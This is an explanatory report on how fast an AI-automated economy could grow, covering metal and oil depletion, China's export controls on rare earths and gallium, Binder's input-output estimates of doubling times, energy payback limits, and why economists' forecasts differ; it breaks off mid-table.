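The practical reason to put data centres in orbit is electricity. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and receives 1,360 watts per square metre, while one at a sunny site on Earth averages about 200 over day and night. An orbital data centre also needs no grid connection or cooling water.

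Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that an orbital data centre would have to radiate all its heat, because space has no air or water to carry it away. Nachtrieb and Smith write of "free radiative cooling" in space, but Zhu and Zhu expect it to require radiators of several square kilometres.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives a similar radiator size. At 300 K (27 °C), an ideal flat radiator gives off 459 watts per square metre from each side, or 918 in total, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres. At 350 K (77 °C) it would need only about 0.6, but the chips would have to run hotter than that. Real radiators would be larger, since they also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels would probably still take up more room, since a gigawatt requires about 2.9 square kilometres of them at 25% efficiency.

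Zhu and Zhu see putting data centres in orbit mainly as a way to keep AI's heat away from the Earth, and note that a data centre would first have to offset the heat from its launch. The world's data centres now draw about 55 gigawatts on average, which warms the planet by only about 0.00003 °C.

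## Whether minerals and fossil fuels would run short

Power stations, data centres and chip factories all take metal to build, and most of the world's energy still comes from finite fossil fuels. The output of mines and oil fields usually gets more expensive before it runs out, so whether a shortage would stop growth depends on how steeply costs rise and whether there are cheaper substitutes.

### How depletion works

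An ore's grade is the percentage of metal in it. At a grade of 2%, a copper mine has to dig up and grind at least 50 tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal, and at 0.5% it needs at least 200. The mine then separates out the copper minerals to make a concentrate that is 20–30% copper (Philibert and Arndt, 2025, *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*). A smelter and a refinery turn the concentrate into pure metal. Smelting costs about the same whatever ore the concentrate came from, but mining and grinding costs rise with the amount of rock.

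The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines reserves as the ore that companies could mine at a profit today. Its broader category, resources, also includes known deposits that may become profitable later and deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found.

Reserves are only part of the total supply, because companies have little reason to prove the existence of ore they will not need for decades. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Companies have since mined 712 million tonnes, and reserves now stand at 980 million. In *Copper*, Flanagan (2026) puts identified resources at 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources at another 3.5 billion. These figures cover only deposits fairly near the surface. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate of 89 billion tonnes in the top 3.3 kilometres of the Earth's crust, but expect companies to find only a small fraction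 of the deeper deposits.

Because mining shrinks a deposit, the usual time-to-limit formula does not apply. If output starts at x₀ a year and grows at rate r, a stock S lasts for

t = (1/r) ln(1 + rS/x₀)

Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, which gives these lifetimes:

| Copper in the ground | Years at constant output | Years if output grows 3% a year | Years if output doubles every year |
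| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserves (980 million tonnes) | 43 | 27 | 5 |
| All resources in the USGS estimate (5 billion) | 220 | 67 | 7 |
| Top 3.3 km of the crust (89 billion) | 3,900 | 160 | 11 |

If output doubled every year, a stock 90 times larger would last only a little over twice as long. No mining industry could expand that fast for long, and rising prices would reduce demand well before the stock ran out.

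### Copper in a much larger economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how much harder copper would be to mine if AI made the economy grow severalfold. In an appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would then take another 800 million tonnes. He uses data on how much copper lies in deposits of each grade to estimate what mines would be digging by then, and applies a simple rule:

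mining cost per tonne of copper ∝ 1/grade

Cost here mainly means the equipment a mine needs per tonne of annual output. The average ore grade has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today.

| Size of the economy | Copper mined in all of history (million tonnes) | Grade of the ore then in use | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining cost, compared with today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
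| 2 times | 1,600 | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

Growing the economy fivefold would halve the copper ore grade, a smaller change than the fourfold fall since 1900. The tenfold case is much more doubtful. It would require 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper by Binder's own rule, but the USGS estimates that only 5 billion remain. The grade would also fall to 0.15%, below the practical minimum of about 0.2% for ordinary mills.

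At a grade of about 0.1% copper, miners would reach what geologists call the mineralogical barrier. Above that grade, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. Below it, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals, and extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically. That takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, so costs that had been rising smoothly would jump.

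Up to that point, costs could rise less than the table suggests, because Binder holds mining technology fixed. Philibert and Arndt report that producing a tonne of copper took 70 gigajoules of energy in 1930, when the average grade was 1.7%, and 69 in 2010, when it was 0.7%. Energy use fell to 53 gigajoules by 1970, mostly because companies moved from underground mines to open pits and improved their equipment, but it rose 30% over the next forty years as technology stopped keeping pace with falling grades. The industry cannot repeat the switch to open pits, and some of the largest mines are now going back underground to reach deeper ore.

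Aluminium can replace copper in many electrical uses, which limits how much copper shortages can cost. It has 61% of copper's conductivity and a third of its density. An aluminium cable with the same resistance as a copper one needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area, which makes it about 1.3 times as thick, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which is acceptable in a factory but awkward where space is tight.

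Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so replacing all the copper mined in a year with half its weight in aluminium would take about 170 terawatt-hours. That is roughly a third of what data centres used in 2025, which is a large amount, but a growing economy could supply it.

### Plentiful metals and awkward ones

Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Iron is plentiful too, and even poor iron ore contains 30% metal, compared with 65% in the best ore. Binder estimates that mining costs for both metals would rise only 1.4-fold in an economy ten times as large.

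| Metal | Cost at 2 times today's economy | At 5 times | At 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Dysprosium is one of the rare earths, a group of metals that occur in the same ores. It keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, but to get one tonne a mine has to process 50 to 100 tonnes of other rare earths that it may not be able to sell. World output of iridium, which is used in one kind of equipment for making hydrogen, is only 7–8 tonnes a year, but another kind works without it.

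Mining accounts for only about 4% of the cost of investment, such as new factories, counting the whole supply chain. If all mining costs doubled, building the same things would therefore cost roughly 4% more. In Binder's model of an automated economy, more expensive metals slow growth only slightly for this reason, while more expensive oil and gas slow it much more.

### Oil, gas and coal

Unlike copper, oil cannot be reused once it is burned. According to Binder, the world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable with current technology. He attributes about a third of past use, or 500 billion barrels, to making the buildings, machines and roads that now exist. Building the same amount again would take 500 billion more, plus 200 to 500 billion for transport, heating and other uses in the meantime.

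Binder's main text puts the limit at an economy four times today's size, but the appendix puts it at about twice. Reaching four times would require three more sets of buildings and machines. At 500 billion barrels per set, they would use all 1,500 billion barrels of remaining oil, leaving none for other uses. If each set takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, oil runs out when the economy is about 2.5 to 3 times its present size.

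Oil would still run out in a gradual transition. At today's rate of 100 million barrels a day, the remaining oil would last only 41 years even if the economy did not grow.

As with copper, the cost of producing oil would rise before supplies ran short. Producers in the Middle East break even at about $27 a barrel, US shale producers at $55 and Arctic producers at $90. Estimates of recoverable oil also change with technology. Landau-Taylor notes that fracking, which extracts oil from shale that was once worthless, accounted for 66% of US output in 2022. Another kind of shale might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, but an economy ten times larger would need far more.

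Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16% of the recoverable total. Binder estimates that it would run short when the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would not run short. The world has mined about 400 billion tonnes and over 9,600 billion remain, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that grew severalfold would therefore have to run mostly on electricity from other sources.

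### Metals for a very large solar build-out

Solar power replaces the demand for fuel with a demand for materials. In a later part of the series, Binder designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible, with thin plastic-backed panels, cables, iron-air batteries and power lines, and compared its needs with world reserves. The last column below divides reserves by the amount needed per terawatt, which gives the number of terawatts each material could support. For comparison, the world now uses about 20 TW, and covering all land with these panels would supply about 6,000 TW.

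| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 TW | World reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
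| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 240 | 11,000 TW |

Caesium and iodine, which are used in the light-absorbing layer of solar panels, would run out first, at three to four times today's energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more. Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium.

Binder expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of the world's land. That is optimistic, since full coverage would take 5.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than the USGS estimate of total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits. The panels also last only about a year, so the figures hold only if recyclers recover nearly all the material from old ones. Even so, world energy use could grow more than twentyfold before tin, nickel or copper reserves ran out, and reserves would probably grow in the meantime.

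### The record of *The Limits to Growth*

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, projected a much worse outcome. In the model, industry draws on a fixed stock of non-renewable resources. As the stock shrinks, a growing share of industry's capital goes into extracting the rest, until there is too little capital to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output then falls, followed by population.

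In Binder's calculation, too, extraction takes more capital as deposits get worse. A major difference is that World3 treats all non-renewable resources as one stock. In the model, cheap aluminium cannot replace scarce copper, and sunlight cannot replace oil.

The book also calculated when individual metals would run out if demand kept growing exponentially. As Landau-Taylor points out, the dates based on known reserves were 1993 for copper and 2003 for aluminium. These were illustrations rather than forecasts, and the book also gave later dates that assumed reserves five times as large. Even that assumption was too low for copper, since the amount mined since 1970 plus current reserves is six times the 1970 reserves.

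The model's broader scenarios have been more accurate. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) notes that in Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, the data most closely matched a scenario ending in collapse. With newer data, Herrington found that two other scenarios fitted best. Growth stops in both, but only one ends in collapse, and the cause is pollution rather than a lack of resources.

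In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to fit the data better. Their version still shows a collapse in the coming decade, though most quantities peak higher and a few years later than in the original.

The model's good fit so far is weak evidence that the collapse will follow. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) point out that researchers can check the model's growth trends against available data but cannot easily check its assumptions about non-renewable resources and lasting pollution. Most of the record comes from the growth phase, when scenarios with very different endings look much alike, as S-curves with different ceilings do. A stronger test is coming soon, because the original standard run has industrial output declining from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s, according to the website Resilience.

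### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned of mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides agreed on a notional $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total had fallen.

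World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich lost the bet and sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The result showed that population growth does not have to make metals more expensive, even over a decade of record growth, but not that metals always get cheaper. Philibert and Arndt report that copper cost around $2,000 a tonne in the 1990s, about $6,000 in the late 2000s and $8,000 to $11,000 in 2025, roughly twice the 1990s price after inflation. Anyone who took Ehrlich's side of the bet on copper in the late 1990s would have won ten years later.

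Prices over a decade are also a poor guide to how much metal is left. World copper reserves tripled between 1995 and 2023, while the price was rising. Reserves and prices can rise together because a higher price makes poorer ore worth mining, which turns resources into reserves.

### Slow mines

Copper could run short even with plenty in the ground, because mining it takes time. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take another 800 million tonnes, which mines would need 35 years to produce at today's output. Producing that much in ten years would require 3.5 times today's output, and producing it in one year would require 35 times. Using more aluminium instead would reduce these figures, but aluminium plants also take time to build.

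New mines often take more than a decade to develop because of permits, local opposition, access to land and the availability of water, according to a paper in IIMP's *Track 6*, a mining conference programme. AI can help companies find ore and run driverless trucks, but it cannot easily shorten a dispute over a village's water supply. A data centre that takes two years to build may therefore need copper from a mine planned in the 2010s.

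Some sources of copper could increase supply faster. Philibert and Arndt expect most new copper to come from expanding existing mines, and think chemically treating waste rock could add 5 million tonnes to output by 2035. The mining column *A quiet revolution is unfolding in the mining sector* reports that the waste ponds of old mines hold about 100 million tonnes of copper. That is more than four years of world output, and companies would not have to dig it up again.

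### Export controls

Governments can cut off supplies much faster than mines can replace them. China mines only 8% of the world's copper but refines almost half. It also refines 85–90% of the world's rare earths, even though they are not especially scarce and every continent has known deposits.

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and optical equipment. In December 2024 it generally banned exports of both metals, as well as antimony and very hard industrial materials, to the United States. It introduced controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and widened them that October.

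In November 2025, after a summit between the Chinese and US presidents, China suspended the ban on gallium and germanium and the wider rare-earth controls for a year. It has now extended both suspensions by only two months, to 10 January 2027 for rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and to 27 January for gallium and germanium, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that a separate ban on sales to the US military never lapsed. An American chipmaker ordering gallium for next spring therefore cannot know whether it will arrive, even though the amount in the ground has hardly changed.

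Other countries can develop their own supplies, but slowly. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, mines elsewhere grew to provide about 30% of the world's needs, but China kept most of the refining. Gallium needs no new mines, because producers extract it as a by-product of making aluminium. A country with alumina refineries could add gallium-extraction equipment to them, but somebody has to pay for it before the next ban, and the plant may lose money if China starts selling cheaply again.

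## How fast an automated economy could expand

Almost every mine, factory and power station needs people to run it, so the number of workers limits how much an economy can produce. If a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists, an eleventh lathe would stand idle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) If factories could also make workers, in the form of robots and computers, extra machines would no longer stand idle, and each expansion of the economy could supply the workers and machines for the next.

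In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek compared this change to the Industrial Revolution, when the economy shifted from relying mainly on land to relying mainly on labour. Labour now receives about two-thirds of output. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* credits much of that shift to coal, which supplied energy without taking up much land. Population, wages and the stock of equipment all grew quickly after 1750, yet land rents stayed almost flat, which suggests that land had stopped limiting growth.

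### A machine that builds machines

Suppose robots run a machine that can build copies of itself. Each machine makes 0.8 new machines a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the owners use every new machine to build more, the stock grows by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, or 70% a year, and doubles in a little over a year. If they reinvest only a fifth of the output and consume the rest, the stock grows by 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06, or 6% a year, and takes almost twelve years to double. The growth rate is then less than a tenth of what it was with full reinvestment, because replacing worn-out machines uses up most of what the owners reinvest.

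No real machine can copy itself without other machines. A factory that makes machines needs steel, for example, and a steel mill needs machines. Suppose that making one machine a year takes one machine in the factory and a quarter of a machine in the mill that supplies it. The total is 1.25 machines, so each machine in the economy yields 1/1.25 = 0.8 new ones a year, as before. Growth reaches 70% only if four-fifths of the machines are in factories and one-fifth are in mills. With any other split, either the factories or the mills have too few machines, which slows growth and leaves the other with spare capacity.

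Economists do the same calculation for a whole country with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder says he came within a couple of percentage points. For each industry, the accounts have to balance:

output = goods used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption

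If consumption is zero and every industry grows at the same rate g, this becomes

x = (A + D + gB) x

where x lists the output of each industry. For every unit of output, A gives the goods used up, D the replacements and B the equipment that must be in place. The solution gives one growth rate and the one mix of industries that can sustain it. That rate is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and it is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes.

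### Binder's estimate for today's technology

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated this rate from 2017 American data covering 398 industries. He assumed that robots and computers do all the work but production methods stay the same. The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as he adds each cost.

| Costs included so far | Doubling time with today's factory hours | Running day and night, with stops for maintenance | Running without any stops |
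| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment and materials only (free labour) | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and drilling | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots can work at night but cutting tools still wear out. The economy would then double in about nine months to 1.2 years with full reinvestment, or in 1.2 to 2.2 years with consumption.

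Replacing workers would add little cost because robots and computers are cheap compared with wages. A humanoid robot contains much the same parts as a car, and Binder assumes a mass-produced body would cost $30,000. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, though it cannot do most human jobs.

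The cost of computing is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much computing a machine worker needs. Binder uses an estimate that 10^15 operations per second would match a human brain, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. On that assumption, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers, at around $3,300 per worker. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, an economy running day and night would double in 18 months instead of 11, not counting the other costs.

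If poorer ores and scarcer oil and gas meant that mining and drilling needed five times as much equipment as today, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 a year. Oil and gas account for about 70% of that drop.

### Construction delays

A half-built factory produces nothing, and waiting for it costs more when everything else is growing fast. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows this with a one-good economy. If each unit of equipment yields k units a year and new equipment starts work after a delay of L years, the growth rate g satisfies

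g = k e^(−gL)

If a machine yields 0.7 machines a year after wear, a six-month delay in building new machines reduces annual growth from 70% to 54%, and a two-year delay reduces it to 35%. With the two-year delay, making the machine ten times as productive would raise growth only to 98%. Once growth is fast, shortening the delay helps more than making machines more productive.

Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use the first materials at the start and the last ones just before the opening, so six months corresponds to a one-year project. That is reasonable for the construction itself, since most factories take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. With an average delay of two years for buildings, an economy running day and night would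 still double in about 17 months, before accounting for depletion and consumption.

Permits and queues could make the real delays much longer. In the third part, Binder leaves out regulatory time, as well as the long waits for turbines and transformers, because those waits reflect a backlog of orders rather than the time it takes to build the equipment. Leaving out the waits is fair for an economy that has already multiplied its turbine factories, but developers would still face them in the first years of a build-out.

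Chip factories are a harder case because a leading-edge one takes about three years to build. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, money tied up for three years could have grown almost sixfold elsewhere, so the factory would in effect cost six times as much. The economy could afford that, since even a tenfold rise in the cost of all robots and computing would lengthen the doubling time by only about seven months. But the input-output tables average over whole industries, so they cannot show whether one specialised supplier, such as the lithography company ASML, could double its output every year. Chips might therefore limit growth at first, as memory does now, even though they make up a small part of the total cost.

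### Who would buy the output

Factories and construction companies would buy most of an automated economy's output. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%. A robot factory sells to a mining company, which sells metal to a machine works, which supplies the next robot factory. Each purchase makes sense as long as the investor expects a return, but the chain must eventually produce something that people want for their own use.

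Ordinary human wants could create enough demand for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would need only about three and a third doublings, or four to seven years at the rates above. Relying on this demand also assumes that people without wages would have money to spend.

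Beyond that point, continued growth would depend more on rivalry. If two countries start with equal output and can both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. Governments that fear their neighbours might therefore keep building long after their citizens had enough. This motive is plausible, but it is a guess about politics, and input-output tables provide no evidence about it.

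Binder's consumption figures come from a standard economic model in which people weigh spending now against having more later. The figures imply that the economy would reinvest a little over half of its output, far more than today. That is plausible because returns would also be much higher, but Binder doubts that any existing model of saving would hold in such unusual conditions.

Automation could also undermine its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund part of investment, and that these savings shrink if machines take over workers' jobs. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough from their own income to pay for further automation without workers' savings. Before that point, very rapid automation could stall by cutting wages too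 soon. They model how this could happen but do not estimate when breakaway would come.

### Better methods without new inventions

Today's factories suit an economy with expensive labour and patient investors. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how robots could use existing knowledge differently. They would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They would also have little reason to build a machine that lasts 30 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in that time, so the machine would be a negligible part of it long before it wore out.

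Some older production methods would become attractive again. Over the past seventy years, American industry has replaced workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed to make each tonne of steel, and as a result the von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. A mill with fifty workers and little machinery, which is a bad choice at human wages, may be a good one when cheap robots can do the work.

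With such changes, and allowing for construction delays, Binder's central estimate is that the economy would double every four to eight months if it reinvested everything. He is confident about the offices but much less confident about how cheaply engineers could build short-lived equipment. The result also relies on estimates of how firms respond to small changes in wages, and those estimates may not hold when the cost of labour falls by more than 90%.

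### Energy payback time

An economy can't grow faster than its energy supply for long, and building power plants takes energy. Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy that was needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if it spends all its output on making more panels, and everything else is free, the growth rate can't exceed

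g ≤ 1/T

where T is the payback time. This panel could therefore support growth of at most 10% a day, or a doubling every seven days.

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. A gas plant takes far less energy to build, because most of the energy it delivers comes from fuel it burns later. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares how fast an economy that no longer has offices could grow with different energy sources. With the present mix of power plants, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, a doubling every seven months. If solar farms supplied all the energy, the maximum would fall to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months.

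This makes Binder's main estimate too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. His table accounts for the switch only by doubling the equipment needed for mining and drilling, which brings growth to 0.70 a year. When he models solar farms with four hours of battery storage directly, growth is 0.45 a year, even before accounting for construction delays and consumption. In his later article, Binder puts the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than one, though cheaper solar panels and batteries would shorten it.

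The lightweight solar power system that Binder designed, with panels that last only a year, could reproduce much faster. Including storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, building it takes 0.9 megajoules of energy for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

The factories that make the panels and cables also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy that energy is spread over little output because most factories are new. If the economy doubled every 16 days, the average machine would be only 23 days old. Building an aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy as making the aluminium it produces in 16 days, so at this growth rate, building cells would add about 70% to the energy needed to make aluminium. Counting factories and the time needed to build them, Binder finds minimum doubling times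 of 9 to 23 days for four versions of the system.

Transport adds more delay, because materials make two or three journeys between the mine and the finished solar farm. Even if each journey took up to twelve days, the minimum doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

These figures are an upper limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy might grow much more slowly. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels and need more precise manufacturing, and Binder accepts that they could limit growth more than energy does. The design also needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The calculation therefore shows that energy need not prevent doubling within weeks, but it gives little reason to expect growth that fast.

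Even at the slower estimated rates, growth would soon approach the heat limit. If the world's energy use doubled every 1.2 to 2.2 years, it would reach 80 times its present level in 8 to 14 years instead of 190, and the waste heat would be enough to cause a degree of warming. Solar power would delay this warming somewhat.

### Starting from today's economy

The present economy has too many shops and offices and too few factories that make machines to grow this fast immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled how quickly it could change if investors always chose what would produce the most growth, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because both industries are now small. Electricity output would take longest to expand, because the industry is already large and power plants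 need a lot of equipment. Binder uses electricity output as his best single measure of the economy's size.

| Share of output invested | Years until electricity output doubles, with no construction delay | With a delay of six months | With a delay of one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

His central estimate for the first doubling is therefore about four years. With 50% of output invested and a six-month delay, the second would take only another 2.3 years, because by then the economy would have enough factories that make machines. Investing more than about 70% of output would not speed up growth, since the industries that make equipment could not expand any faster.

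Investors could start with little money. In a simpler version of the model, they put a share of national output into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of output a year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. A robot economy that starts 130 times smaller needs only a few more doublings to reach the same size, so a country could not delay the process for long by keeping investment low, unless it stopped the robot economy from reinvesting.

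In the model, automation works everywhere from the start and investors make no mistakes. Real companies would first have to learn how to run factories without people, and their competition for machinery during the boom would raise the prices of physical goods for a while. But companies may automate a good deal of production before AI can do every job, in which case part of the build-out would already be done.

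The number of robots would rise from almost none to more than 20 million in four years and hundreds of millions in eight. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. But *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) points out that having more robots does not yet speed up robot production, because people and ordinary machines still make them. Even a billion humanoids by 2050 would be only about one for every ten people.

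### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder starts from full automation. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins earlier, when AI can think as well as people but good robots are still scarce. In this first stage, AI directs human workers. For example, someone repairing a pump might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI explains each step. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could double what each worker produces, better organisation could triple what firms produce, and office workers switching to manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

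That estimate looks high. The threefold gain assumes AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best. Binder cites American data in which a factory near the top of its industry gets only about 50% more output than the average factory from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the variation between factories to things AI could change, such as management. People retraining as builders would also need tools and materials, which other industries would have to produce first.

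In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so it could replace its own capital in about two years. Running day and night under better management would shorten that to about one year.

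The second method calculates how long a robot takes to earn back its price. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would take five months, close to the six months in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But that price covers the cost of the factory only if the factory runs for many years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, factories would have to pay for themselves much sooner, so each robot would cost more. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this, and for cheaper planning by AI, and again estimate about a year.

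This roughly matches Binder's result, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the first method is a simplified version of his, and Forethought says he helped suggest it. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, so even the cautious estimates imply growth several times faster than now.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as factories gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. If robots became half as expensive to make after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. However, the historical data come from industries that usually had decades to learn, and some lessons take time to appear,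 such as which parts fail after five years of use.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on a very small scale. Forethought takes days or weeks as a rough guide to the fastest possible doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but flies grow on fruit, which already contains most of the substances they need, while an industrial economy has to make its materials from rock, air and water.

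### Whether full automation is a fair premise

Both estimates depend on robots that can do all the physical work in the supply chain. The estimates don't require machines to replace every doctor, lawyer or babysitter, because none of those jobs is needed to build a power station. Binder argues that an AI system able to do any job remotely could also control a robot, since many remote jobs already require reasoning about space and movement. He adds that robot hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, but they had no machine that could control the arms for them.

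AI may still take much longer to become good at physical tasks than at language. Forethought notes that companies have plenty of documents to train AI on but must pay to collect data about physical tasks. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much simpler than repairing a blast furnace.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores what such a gap would mean for growth. Moravec's paradox is that reasoning is often easier for machines than movement, which comes naturally to people. In the paper's example, AI can do all the mental work after 11.5 years but takes over the physical work later, within a century. Those dates assume that computing power grows 22% a year. AI compute sales now grow 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the same increases in computing power would take 2.5 years for mental work and at most 22 for physical work. Both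 timetables assume that robots need only more computing power, not better training data or hands.

Binder's calculation assumes full automation, so it cannot settle the matter. As Grilo (2026) notes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder accepts part of this, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. Even a few tasks that only people can do could change the forecast, depending on how easily the economy can manage with less of that work.

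## Why forecasts of a sudden and a gradual transition differ

Some economists expect AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point to yearly growth, while output doubles every year or two in Binder's model. The forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about whether machines can take over nearly all work, how quickly organisations put them to use, and whether anyone deliberately slows the process. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to tasks that machines cannot do.

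### One task in twenty

Suppose making a product requires twenty tasks of one hour each, and twenty workers do one task each. Together they make one product an hour. Machines then take over nineteen of the tasks and do them instantly and for free. If all twenty workers move to the last task, they can make twenty products an hour. Output cannot rise further until the workers become faster or machines can do the last task too. If the other nineteen workers cannot do that task, output does not rise at all.

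This example assumes that nothing can replace the human task. Real firms can often manage with a little less of it, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the gain as 20^(σ/(1−σ)) when machines do 95% of tasks infinitely well and nobody changes jobs. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, the gain is twenty times larger.

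| σ | Gain if workers stay where they are | Gain if all workers move to the remaining tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no substitution) | none | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
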